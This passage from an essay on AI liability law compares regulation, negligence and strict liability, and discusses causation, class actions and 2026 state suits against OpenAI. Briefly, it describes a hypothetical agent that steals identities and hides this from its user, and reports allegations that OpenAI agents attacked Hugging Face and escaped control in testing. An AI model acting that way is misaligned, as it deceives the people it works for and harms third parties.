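The best argument for liability is usually that developers know more than regulators about the harm they might do. In Shavell's 1983 model, the regulator doesn't know how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard for all. Suppose a second developer sells a similar agent to half as many users, so that the same fault would do $40 million of harm. Testing would cost it $20 million and prevent only $16 million of harm. If users claimed all their losses, liability would lead the large developer to test and the small one not to, for a combined gain of $12 million. A rule requiring both to test would waste $4 million on the small developer and reduce the gain to $8 million. But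 if users claimed only a quarter of their losses, neither developer would test under liability, and the rule would be better.

Regulators sometimes know more than firms, particularly about dangers that firms share. Shavell extends his model to a case where firms underestimate such a danger. Liability then leaves them too careless even if victims always sue, because firms base their precautions on the risk they perceive. An AI regulator that received incident reports from every developer might notice a pattern that no single developer could see.

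The chance that a developer will escape suit favours regulation in cases B and C, and a developer's limited assets favour it in case D. Administrative cost doesn't clearly favour either regulation or liability. Regulators have to supervise every developer, including those that would never have hurt anyone, whereas courts act only after someone sues. But litigation is expensive, so victims receive less than half of what defendants pay.

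Shavell's 1984 article concludes that liability should mainly control ordinary accidents, while significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation. Diffuse AI harm has more in common with pollution than with a typical car crash. Governments can also combine the two approaches. In the 1983 model, the best combination is usually a minimum standard somewhat lower than regulators would set on their own, with liability pushing the more dangerous firms to exceed it. This works only if victims sue often enough. When lawsuits are very unlikely, adding liability doesn't improve safety, because no firm does more than the regulator requires.

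### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is much more optimistic about liability. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) begins with experts' disagreement about how dangerous AI is. Regulators must decide how serious a risk is before writing rules about it, and a divided society may end up with rules that are far too weak or too strict. Courts don't need that agreement, because they can wait and charge developers for the harm that occurs. Liability also gives developers a continuing reason to look for better precautions, whereas a firm that has met a regulator's requirements has little reason to go further.

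Courts may not need to agree about a risk in advance, but liability is most likely to make developers careful when they understand the risk themselves. A developer that wrongly thinks its model is safe will not expect to pay for accidents and will take few precautions. Making it pay later may teach other developers a lesson, but it will not prevent the harm to the first victims.

Weil prefers strict liability because courts usually ask narrow questions about negligence. If the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, a court will ask whether he was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people or whether he should have bought a smaller car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way. They would ask whether a company used established safety techniques, which the accident model counts as care, but not whether it should have released that kind of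 AI model at all, which counts as activity.

In an earlier essay, *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability because they remain dangerous however careful people are. He imagines that OpenAI carries out all the standard tests on a new model, and someone then gets round its safeguards to run a huge internet scam. The victims would probably lose a negligence case, even if the company's engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

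In another of Weil's examples, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities with fraudulent emails. It hides this from the user, who has done nothing wrong. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented the theft. There may be no such precaution. Weil thinks the developer should pay anyway if neither the user nor any firm that modified the agent could reasonably have foreseen what the agent would do.

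He is particularly concerned about people who have no dealings with the AI company. If another person's agent steals someone's identity, the victim can't switch to a competitor as a dissatisfied customer could. Without liability, the developer and its customers get the agent's benefits while strangers bear much of the risk.

Weil considers liability a poor remedy for structural harms and for harms with long, complicated causes, and he notes that nobody could bring a tort suit over AI-generated misinformation. He also thinks companies will do too little safety research even if they expect to pay for accidents, because competitors share the benefits. His case for liability therefore applies best to injuries with identifiable victims, like the identity thefts. It also applies to case B if enough users bring claims, but less so to case C.

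### Innovation and legal uncertainty

Weil was answering Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, who had argued in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that it was too early to rely on liability as the main way of regulating AI. Frazier thought some lawsuits were justified, including the one Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots and killed himself. But he worried that judges without technical expertise would steer the development of AI in ways they didn't intend, and that nobody had settled what legislators meant by terms such as "unreasonable risk".

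Frazier was also concerned that so many US states were writing their own rules. More than 1,000 AI bills were under consideration across the country at the time, most of them in the states. Large companies have staff to track such laws, but small ones may not, and he feared that firms would produce paperwork instead of making their products safer. He wanted Congress to set a single national policy.

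Most of these objections apply more to negligence than to strict liability. A judge who applies strict liability doesn't have to decide how much testing was reasonable. Weil adds that strict liability sets no required precautions that could vary by US state. States could still disagree about which losses count and which firm in the supply chain should pay, so some of the uncertainty Frazier describes would remain.

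Shavell's survey shows that if courts sometimes misjudge how careful a firm was, firms will often take more care than the law requires, to leave a margin of safety. The developer in case B might pay for a second round of tests that prevents very little harm. The extra tests would not make the agent more dangerous, but they would be wasteful, and a small company would find them harder to afford.

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, is more concerned about innovation. He points out that legal waivers have protected COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media from much of their potential liability. Software companies have protected themselves with contracts that offer their products as they are, disclaim responsibility for what goes wrong, and give customers no real chance to negotiate. They have also been hard to sue for negligence because there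 is no agreed standard of care for writing software. Ball calls software the main source of American innovation and growth over the last two decades, and he fears that tort liability could halt both.

Ball's examples show that these industries grew with limited liability, but not that they would have failed without it. Vaccine makers and rocket companies also need government approval, so their experience doesn't support leaving AI free of both liability and regulation. Ball isn't sure that AI should keep the protection other software has enjoyed, and he doubts that it can. Apple has paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and fines over its management of iPhone batteries, and a court has allowed liability for a Snap feature that displayed users' speed and led to serious car crashes.

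Ball therefore suggests several compromises. Developers could accept a central regulator in exchange for limits on their liability, or courts could protect companies that follow industry best practices. More ambitiously, he suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts that divide the risks of each use. A developer might offer to cover millions of dollars in losses for a florist but much less for a hospital, where mistakes are more dangerous. Developers that took part would be protected from tort claims.

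A reader of the newsletter replied that contracts don't solve the main problem. A bystander has made no agreement with the developer, and if the developer is careless but owes nothing, the bystander bears the loss. The reader argued that this is hard to justify because the developer is more to blame and could have prevented the harm more easily. Ball's contracts could include payments to bystanders, but the developer and its customer would have little reason to offer generous ones unless the law made them liable.

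Weil argues that liability should do little to slow innovation in a technology whose benefits greatly exceed its harms. Developers could pay for the harms, raise prices somewhat and still profit. They would hold back only when the expected harms came close to the benefits, and at that point society should want them to.

This answer assumes that developers and their customers receive most of the benefits. A developer that receives only a small share of them may withdraw a worthwhile model if it must pay for all the harm, as the developer in case A might if it owed the workers their full losses. Customers who gain a lot from a model will usually pay more for it, so the problem should be most serious when the benefits go to other people, such as patients whose doctors learn from AI-assisted medical research. In those cases Ball's concern is reasonable, although a subsidy for the research would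 solve the problem and still let injured people be compensated.

### When customers and regulators already demand safety

In case B, the victims are the developer's own customers, who can punish it without going to court. Polinsky and Shavell argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that lawsuits by customers often add too little safety to justify their cost, because the makers of widely sold products already have strong reasons to avoid accidents. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated without warning, although the cars may not have had a mechanical fault.

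Well-informed users could have the same effect in case B. If the agent has 2 million users, overcharges cost each user an average of $20 a year without testing and $4 with it. The tests cost the developer $10 per user. Users who knew this would be willing to pay $10 more for a tested agent, so the developer would test even if nobody could sue.

Polinsky and Shavell review several industries in which lawsuits became much more common without any clear improvement in safety. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims and legal defence in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the rate of fatal accidents fell no faster than before. Makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced an average of two lawsuits a year in 1978–1980 and 217 a year in 1985–1987, and the vaccine stayed the same. A study of US motor vehicle deaths from 1950 to 1988 found no measurable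 benefit from product liability. The study also examined five safety problems and concluded that lawsuits had not been necessary to fix any of them, though they may have sped up some of the fixes.

Liability can make people less safe. Polinsky and Shavell cite research finding that strict liability increased accidents in small aircraft because it reduced sales of new planes, and people kept flying older, more dangerous ones. Something similar could happen with AI if fear of lawsuits delayed a safer model and customers kept using the older one.

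These findings don't prove that liability has no effect. Accident rates depend on many things that changed over the same decades, and Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that market pressure and regulation may be unusually strong in the industries they reviewed. Pilots, for example, have a strong reason to check that an aircraft is safe before flying it. The US Food and Drug Administration's centre for drugs had about 3,000 employees when they wrote in 2010, and federal investigators examine every civil aircraft accident, while AI has no comparable system.

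Polinsky and Shavell also say that customers exert little pressure when losses are small, rare, delayed, concealed or hard to trace to the product. The overcharges in case B are small, and the extra injuries in case C are hard to trace. Their doubts about lawsuits are therefore weaker for diffuse harm, but lawsuits are also less effective there, because customers can't sue over losses they don't notice. A few successful claims can still help by alerting journalists, other customers and regulators to a fault.

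They think the case for liability is stronger when a firm injures strangers, such as fishermen affected by an oil spill. The patients in case D who lose their hospital care may never have bought anything from the developer, so the developer would lose no business from them.

### Evidence from roads and hospitals

No-fault car insurance provides one of the best tests of whether liability affects behaviour. Under a no-fault law, each driver's own insurer pays for their injuries, whoever caused the crash, and the law limits their right to sue the other driver. Sixteen US states had adopted such laws by 1975. If liability makes drivers more careful, these laws should have increased road deaths.

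Researchers disagreed for years about whether no-fault car insurance, which limits drivers' liability for accidents, increased traffic deaths. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, recount that a 1982 study found an increase, but a second team repeated it with more years of data and found the opposite. Other researchers found no significant effect. Most US states that introduced no-fault made insurance compulsory at the same time, and earlier researchers had not separated the effects of the two changes.

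Cohen and Dehejia used data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998 to estimate the effects separately. They found that limiting drivers' liability increased road deaths by about 6%. Six percent of the roughly 40,000 annual US road deaths would be 2,400. They also cite studies that found more deaths under no-fault laws in Quebec, Australia and New Zealand.

They also tested for moral hazard by studying compulsory insurance laws, which led some drivers to buy insurance they would otherwise have gone without. When these laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers, deaths rose, which suggests that people drove less carefully once an insurer would pay for their accidents. Developers can also buy insurance, which could weaken the effect of liability on them. Shavell explains in his survey that an insurer can restore the incentive to be careful by charging careless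 firms higher premiums, but only if it can observe how careful they are.

Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001), in *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, studied deaths in all US states from 1968 to 1994. Knowledge at Wharton describes a version of the study with data from 1982 to 1994. The fatal accident rate was about 15% lower in no-fault states than in the others, but drivers in the other states sped more, drank more alcohol and drove further on dangerous rural roads. After adjusting for these differences, and for the possibility that states adopted no-fault because they had many accidents, the researchers estimated that no-fault raised the death rate by between 5.5% and 9.9%. They suggested keeping no-fault but charging bad drivers much higher premiums.

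The two estimates are similar, though both depend on how well the researchers adjusted for other differences between US states. The rise in deaths is a little surprising, because no-fault laws mostly prevented lawsuits over less serious injuries, and families could generally still sue over a death. The most likely explanation is that drivers became less careful in general, despite the danger to their own lives. This suggests that liability can matter even when people have other strong reasons to be careful. An AI company's managers face no such physical danger from a faulty shopping agent, so liability might matter more to them.

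The evidence from medicine is more mixed. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, studied five US states that in the early 2000s capped the damages patients could receive for pain and suffering and other non-financial losses. They compared changes in standard measures of harmful events in hospitals in those states with changes elsewhere (summarized in Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law*). Preventable harm became more common after the caps.

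*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* reached the less encouraging conclusion that liability played "at most a modest role" in improving care. It examined damage caps and similar reforms, using hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008. The two studies used different measures and periods, so both could be right. Caps also leave most of a hospital's liability in place, so neither study shows what would happen if patients couldn't sue at all. In Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a review of Zabinski and Black's work described four decades of research on tort law's deterrent effect as "maddeningly inconclusive".

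The direction of these effects probably carries over to AI better than their size does. An AI company with lawyers and accountants is more likely than a driver to calculate its expected liability, and it can protect millions of users at once by changing one model. But AI developers may not know which precaution would prevent a new kind of failure, whereas drivers and doctors know a great deal about how accidents happen in their work. Higher expected liability can lead a developer to look for new precautions or delay a release, but the developer can't adopt a precaution that nobody has invented.

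The largest difference is in how often victims can sue. A person injured in a crash usually knows who the other driver was, and a hospital patient knows who treated her. The studies therefore measure what happens when lawmakers weaken a real threat of liability. In case C, each victim can show only a 1 in 11 chance that the chatbot caused her injury. A developer that expects every such claim to fail has almost no liability to fear, under either negligence or strict liability, unless courts find a way to connect the extra injuries to its product.

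## Tracing scattered harm to a developer

A person who sues a developer has to prove that the developer's act was both a cause in fact and a proximate cause of her loss. An act is a cause in fact if the loss would not have happened without it (the but-for test). It is also a proximate cause if its link to the loss is close enough for a court to impose liability. Ben-Shahar (1997), in *Causation and Forseeability*, illustrates the difference with an 1899 case in which a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. The speeding was a but-for cause of the accident because at a lower speed the streetcar would have been somewhere else when the tree fell. But speeding does not make a streetcar more likely to be hit by a falling tree, and the court did not count it against the driver.

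In a negligence case, a defendant is liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Suppose a stadium needs a 10-foot fence and its owner builds a 9-foot one. The owner is liable if a ball clears the fence at nine and a half feet and hits someone, but not if it clears it at 12 feet, because a 10-foot fence wouldn't have stopped it. Similarly, a developer that skipped its safety tests could escape liability for injuries that the tests would not have prevented.

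AI makes causation hard to prove because several firms may stand between the model and the victim, and because many of the injuries also happen without AI. Many layoffs do, for example, so it is hard to prove that AI caused a particular one. Some losses are also too small to be worth suing over.

### Several firms between model and victim

A developer doesn't automatically escape liability because other firms stand between it and the people harmed. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) explains that people injured by a product could once sue only the firm that had sold it to them. In the early twentieth century, *MacPherson v. Buick*, a case about a defective car, allowed injured drivers and pedestrians to sue the manufacturer directly.

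Makers of components can be liable too. *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019) concerned equipment, such as turbines, that left the factory without asbestos. Asbestos parts from other companies were added later, and people who worked near the equipment fell ill. The US Supreme Court held that the equipment's manufacturers could be liable for failing to warn of the danger, partly because they were often better placed to warn than the makers of the parts. Sharkey argues that the developer of a base model could likewise be liable for a defective component, or for doing nothing once it learns that customers are adapting the model for dangerous uses.

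This argument is reasonable, but it would help the users in case B less than people with physical injuries, because the users' losses are purely economic. The Court also limited its ruling to maritime law and to products that need the dangerous part to work. If the fault lay in how a retailer connected the shopping agent to its payment system, the developer could reply that its model did not need a faulty connection to work.

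When two firms contributed to a loss, a court may have to divide the damages between them. Ben-Shahar describes two fires that merge and destroy a field. Alone, the first had a 10% chance of destroying it and the second a 20% chance, but together they had a 50% chance. One proposal assigns each fire its own risk plus half of the extra 20 percentage points, so the shares are 40% and 60%. Another method divides the damages in proportion to the risk each fire added to the other's, which was 30 points for the first and 40 for the second, so the shares are about 43% and 57%. Several scholars have concluded that any such formula is arbitrary. A model that misreads prices and an application that doesn't ask users to confirm purchases could combine in the same way.

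How courts divide damages among the responsible firms matters more for deterrence than for redress. Some US states let a victim collect the full amount from any one of the firms, and the firms then have to settle their shares among themselves.

### Injuries that also happen without AI

In case C, the chatbot causes 100 of the 1,100 injuries, so each victim can show only a 9.1% chance that it caused hers. American courts normally require a chance above 50%. All 1,100 claims therefore fail, and the developer pays nothing for the 100 injuries it caused. Strict liability wouldn't change this, because the victims would still have to prove causation. Making the developer disprove causation, as new EU rules allow in some hard cases, wouldn't help either, because the developer could point out that each injury had a 90.9% chance of having another cause.

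No claim would succeed unless the chatbot more than doubled the number of injuries. If it added 1,000 injuries to the 1,000 that would have happened anyway, the chance that it caused any given victim's injury would be exactly 50%, and the developer would owe nothing. If it added 1,001, the developer would owe full damages to all 2,001 victims, about twice the harm it did. A developer that never exceeds the threshold escapes liability every time, which Ben-Shahar calls the problem of "recurring misses", so it has no financial reason to prevent the injuries.

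The main alternative is proportional liability, under which the developer pays each victim her loss multiplied by the probability that it caused the injury. Suppose each injury in case C costs the victim $110,000. Each of the 1,100 victims would then receive 9.1% of this, or $10,000:

| Rule | Developer pays | The 100 people the chatbot injured receive | The other 1,000 receive |
|---|---|---|---|
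| Chance must exceed 50% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Proportional liability | $11 million | $1 million | $10 million |
| If anyone could identify the 100 | $11 million | $11 million | $0 |

Proportional liability makes the developer pay $11 million, exactly the harm it caused, but only $1 million of that goes to the people it injured. Each of them receives something, but only $10,000 for a $110,000 loss. The other $10 million goes to people whose injuries had other causes.

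The legal scholar David Kaye defended the 50% threshold in 1982 by arguing that it minimises total error, measured as the difference between what each person receives and what they should have received. In case C, rejecting every claim underpays 100 people by $110,000 each, a total error of $11 million. Proportional liability underpays those 100 people by $100,000 each and overpays the other 1,000 by $10,000 each, a total error of $20 million.

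Kaye's calculation leaves out deterrence, and Shavell showed in 1985 that proportional liability deters much better. Suppose the developer could spend $2 million to prevent half of the extra injuries. Under the 50% threshold, this would save it nothing in damages, but under proportional liability it would save $5.5 million. All the mistakes under the threshold also favour the developer. Proportional liability seems the better rule even though it produces more mistakes, because the developer pays the right total instead of paying nothing every year.

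Proportional liability is more expensive to run because there are more claims, each may involve more defendants, and courts have to estimate the probability of causation instead of only deciding whether it exceeds 50%. If victims kept only 46 cents of each dollar the developer paid, the figure Shavell cites for lawsuits generally, each would keep about $4,600 of a $10,000 payment.

The 9.1% would also be hard to establish. A yearly count of about 1,000 unrelated injuries would usually vary by chance by up to 60 or so from its average, so a rise of 100 would stand out but a rise of 30 would not. Even a clear rise could have another cause, such as an ageing population or doctors recording the injury more often.

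### Using chat records to narrow the odds

Better records could improve some victims' chances. Suppose chat logs showed that only 180 of the 1,100 had asked the chatbot about their condition, and that all 100 extra injuries were among them. There would be a 56% chance that the chatbot caused any given injury in this group, so all 180 would win full damages under the ordinary rule. The 100 would recover all their losses, but the developer would also pay for 80 injuries it didn't cause.

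One argument for the 50% threshold is that victims have a strong reason to look for this kind of evidence, since they get nothing without it. But the developer usually holds the logs, and under the threshold it benefits if nobody can tell the victims apart. Proportional liability gives it more reason to produce evidence that could rule out some claims. The legal scholars Ariel Porat and Alex Stein proposed a more direct solution, which is to make a firm liable for uncertainty that it created or could best have prevented. A developer that deleted its logs could then be liable for making causation impossible to prove. This rule might encourage developers to keep many private conversations, so it would need limits on how long they keep the logs and who may read them.

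A more radical proposal is to have the developer pay everyone exposed to the risk, whether or not they become ill. If 11 million people used the chatbot in case C, the developer would owe each of them $1. It would still pay $11 million and would have the same reason to be careful, but an injured person would receive $1 for a $110,000 loss.

### Market-share liability

Courts have used a form of proportional liability when victims knew what had injured them but not who had made it. The plaintiff in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell, blamed her tumour on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, and Sindell couldn't find out which one had made her mother's pills. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay a part of her damages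 equal to its share of the market, unless it proved it hadn't made the pills.

Dividing damages by market share worked because the companies used the same formula. A company that sold 40% of the pills probably caused about 40% of the injuries. It would pay 40% of the damages in every case, including cases where another company's pills caused the injury, and over many cases it would pay for roughly the harm it had caused.

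AI models are not interchangeable in this way. Suppose two developers in case C have equal numbers of users, but the careless developer's model causes 90 of the extra injuries and the careful developer's causes 10. Under market-share liability, each pays $5.5 million. The careless developer should pay $9.9 million and the careful one $1.1 million, so the careful developer subsidises its rival. Each also has too little reason to improve. A developer that prevents one injury reduces total damages by $110,000, but its own bill falls by only $55,000 because its rival gets half the benefit. Ben-Shahar notes that this weak incentive exists even when products are identical, and disappears when one firm has the whole market.

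Courts could adjust each developer's share of the damages for how often its model causes injuries, but they would need reliable injury rates for every model and version. American courts have mostly refused to extend market-share liability to products such as asbestos and lead paint, partly because some versions were more dangerous than others.

AI victims may need market-share liability less often than Sindell did. She was trying to trace pills from decades earlier, whereas a chatbot user generally knows which chatbot she used and may still have the conversation. In case C, it is unclear whether any chatbot caused the injury. Market-share liability doesn't resolve that uncertainty, although it could help divide the $11 million among developers once a court accepted proportional liability.

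### Class actions

In case B, a class action could make the developer liable for the full $80 million. If the developer expected a successful class action every time its agent failed, it would have reason to test the agent.

How much users receive depends largely on how the money is paid out. If a settlement paid $80 million and the lawyers took a quarter, a direct credit to every affected bank account would give each user $30. Many settlements instead require people to submit a claim. The US Federal Trade Commission studied consumer class actions in 2019 and found that in the median case only 9% of the people notified did so. At that rate, 180,000 users would receive their $40, or $7.2 million in total. If the developer could keep the unclaimed money, it would also lose most of its incentive to test.

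The developer might also be able to prevent the class action through its terms of service. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on phones the company had advertised as free. Their contract required them to bring disputes individually in arbitration, and the US Supreme Court enforced that requirement. Users who bought the shopping agent under similar terms would probably have to pursue their $40 claims individually.

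Class actions are less useful in case C. Combining 1,100 claims that each have a 9.1% chance doesn't raise that chance, so the class would lose under the ordinary rule. But if courts accepted proportional liability, a class action would be a sensible way to apply it. The victims could pay for one statistical study instead of 1,100, and a court could set a single schedule of payments.

### Public nuisance and government suits

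A US state can sue a developer without finding customers who are willing to sue, and the customers' arbitration agreements with the developer generally don't bind the state. It may sue under consumer protection law, to recover its own costs, or over a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. Blocking a road or polluting a river can be one. The court can order the defendant to stop the nuisance and pay to fix the damage, which lawyers call abatement.

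This avoids part of the problem in case C. A US state can show that its hospitals treated 100 more patients without knowing which 100 people the chatbot injured, but it still has to prove that the chatbot caused the increase. Florida made this easier in its dispute with tobacco companies by passing a 1994 law that let it use statistics to prove causation when it sued to recover public medical costs. The law also allowed market-share liability, but only for products that were substantially interchangeable among brands.

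Judges disagree about how far public nuisance should extend. Oklahoma won a $465 million judgment against the drugmaker Johnson & Johnson over opioids, but the state's highest court overturned it in 2021, holding that public nuisance law does not cover the sale of a lawful product. AI developers could make the same argument.

### What tobacco and opioid settlements paid

In 1998 the largest American tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 US states about $206 billion over 25 years. Four other states, including Florida, had already settled for about $40 billion. The states had sued largely to recover what they had spent treating sick smokers. Smokers received nothing directly, though they could still bring their own lawsuits.

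The states were mostly free to spend the money as they liked. The US Government Accountability Office found that between 2000 and 2005 they put about 30% of it into health care, 23% into covering budget shortfalls and only 3.5% into tobacco control. Some of the health spending must have helped people with smoking-related diseases, but it wasn't compensation for their injuries.

The settlement probably did more for prevention. The companies' payments depend partly on how many cigarettes they sell, so the settlement works much like a cigarette tax, and the companies raised prices sharply. Higher prices discourage smoking. They also meant that people who still smoked, including some already ill from cigarettes, paid much of the settlement's cost.

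Opioid manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion, again mostly to US states and local governments. These agreements generally have stricter spending rules. The largest, a $26 billion deal in 2021 with Johnson & Johnson and three distributors, requires participating states and local governments to spend at least 85% of what they receive on responding to the epidemic, for example through addiction treatment. This can help people who became addicted, but it doesn't replace a family's lost income.

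The settlement with Purdue Pharma, which makes the opioid OxyContin, is unusual because it sets aside money for individuals. A bankruptcy judge approved it in November 2025. A little over $850 million of the about $7.4 billion total, or roughly 12%, is for injured people and their families. Claimants need evidence that they took one of Purdue's drugs, and that evidence can be hard to find many years later.

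Both sets of settlements show that governments can collect very large sums for harms that individuals struggle to prove. They provided much weaker redress, because little of the money went directly to victims, and it arrived long after many of them had died.

### Current suits against OpenAI

US states are now using similar methods against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) counts roughly 80 injury and state government lawsuits against the company. The state suits are at an early stage.

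Florida sued first, on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT has contributed to deaths, self-harm, addiction and cognitive decline, and that OpenAI misled people about its safety. The claims include negligence, strict liability for a defective product, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance. Florida wants a court to stop the alleged deception and bar OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without proper notice and parental consent. It also seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation and damages, including punitive damages.

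It is doubtful that any of this would reach injured people. Florida refers to damage to its citizens as well as to the state, and some of its claims ask for restitution, which would return money to consumers. But it doesn't propose a compensation fund or a way to distribute damages. OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* points out that penalties go to the state and that victims have no fund to apply to.

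Eight more US states filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They all accuse OpenAI of breaking consumer protection laws by marketing ChatGPT as safe, as Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*. This avoids some of the difficulty in case C, because a state can show that a company's safety claims were misleading without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The states want fines of up to $50,000 per violation, the deletion of user data and limits on testing advanced models, according to Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026). Those remedies could make OpenAI more careful, but they wouldn't compensate injured users.

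OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) suggests the states have reason to expect a settlement. In August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay $18 billion and adopt new child-safety measures to settle claims by nearly every US state. Chat GPT Is Eating the World gives the figure as $16.7 billion.

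California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over a break-in that July at Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform over two and a half days. California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state argues that OpenAI's practices endanger the public and are therefore a public nuisance. In a statement carried in Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

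California is seeking restitution, the surrender of any profits from the alleged practices, court orders to end those practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. Such penalties can far exceed the harm. If a court treated each of the 2 million overcharges in case B as a violation, one defendant could owe $5 billion for $80 million of losses. Courts have some discretion over how they count violations, so a developer can't easily predict what it would owe. The threat of these penalties may still be useful when very few victims would sue.

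Restitution is the part of California's request most likely to benefit individuals, but it covers only money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained. OpenAI might have to refund any subscribers it misled about safety. Hugging Face, which had to investigate the attack, and the customers whose five datasets the agents accessed would probably have to bring their own claims. The same limit would be a serious problem in case B, because the shops, not the developer, received the $40 charges.

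## When the harm exceeds what a developer can pay

Even if a court traces an entire loss to one developer, victims can collect only what the developer has. A firm is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. In case D, the developer's $5 billion would cover only 12.5% of the $40 billion loss. The shortfall also makes the disaster more likely, because it reduces what the developer is willing to spend on safety.

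### How limited assets weaken liability

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm treats any liability above its assets as if it only equalled its assets. A person with $30,000 loses the same amount to a $100,000 judgment as to a $30,000 one. In the basic accident model, a strictly liable firm with assets y therefore minimises

x + p(x) min(y, h),

where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm.

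Suppose the developer in case D could spend $200 million a year on tighter controls over its agents, which would cut the yearly chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. The controls would prevent $400 million of expected harm a year, twice what they cost. But the developer can lose only $5 billion, so under strict liability the controls would save it $50 million a year, and it declines to adopt them. It would need $20 billion in assets for the savings to cover the cost.

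Shavell found that negligence works somewhat better here, because adopting the required controls removes the developer's whole expected liability instead of half. The controls then pay for themselves once the developer has $10 billion:

| Developer's assets | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Does it spend the $200 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | $100 million | No |
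| $12 billion | $120 million | $240 million | Only under negligence |
| $25 billion | $250 million | $500 million | Yes |
| $40 billion | $400 million | $800 million | Yes |

As in case B, this advantage leaves victims worse off. If a careful developer worth $12 billion caused a disaster, they could collect $12 billion under strict liability and nothing under negligence.

Limited assets also encourage developers to release systems that aren't worth the risk. Even with the controls, the agents in case D cost society an expected $600 million a year, made up of $200 million for the controls and $400 million in harm. The developer skips the controls and expects to pay $100 million in damages, so it would release agents worth $150 million a year, although society would lose far more than it gained.

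The developer also has little reason to buy insurance. Without the controls, insurance for the full $40 billion would cost $800 million a year at a fair price, and $700 million of that would pay for losses that otherwise fall on victims. In Shavell's model, a firm that cares only about its average profit buys no insurance if its assets are smaller than the harm. A firm that dislikes risk may buy some, but only if it has enough assets to protect.

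### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, the chatbot company that Megan Garcia sued after her son's death, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

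Lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration, first reported by 404 Media. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026, and in August it was still losing $8–9 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month. A company in that position has little left to lose, so the threat of another lawsuit gives it little reason to spend more on safety.

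The auction in early December raised more than the early bids Character.ai had received. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) gives the winning bid for the app, brand and AI models as over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Separately, Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for December 7 and 8.

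Investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, but a developer's valuation is a poor guide to what its victims could collect, because much of that value can disappear before they are paid.

Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that several families had settled their injury and wrongful death suits earlier in 2026 for undisclosed amounts. If the company still owed any of that money in October, those families are now creditors. People who had not settled must claim against whatever the company has left after the sale. Injury claims normally rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and share what remains with other unsecured debts. The October filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not explain how the company would treat the lawsuits against it.

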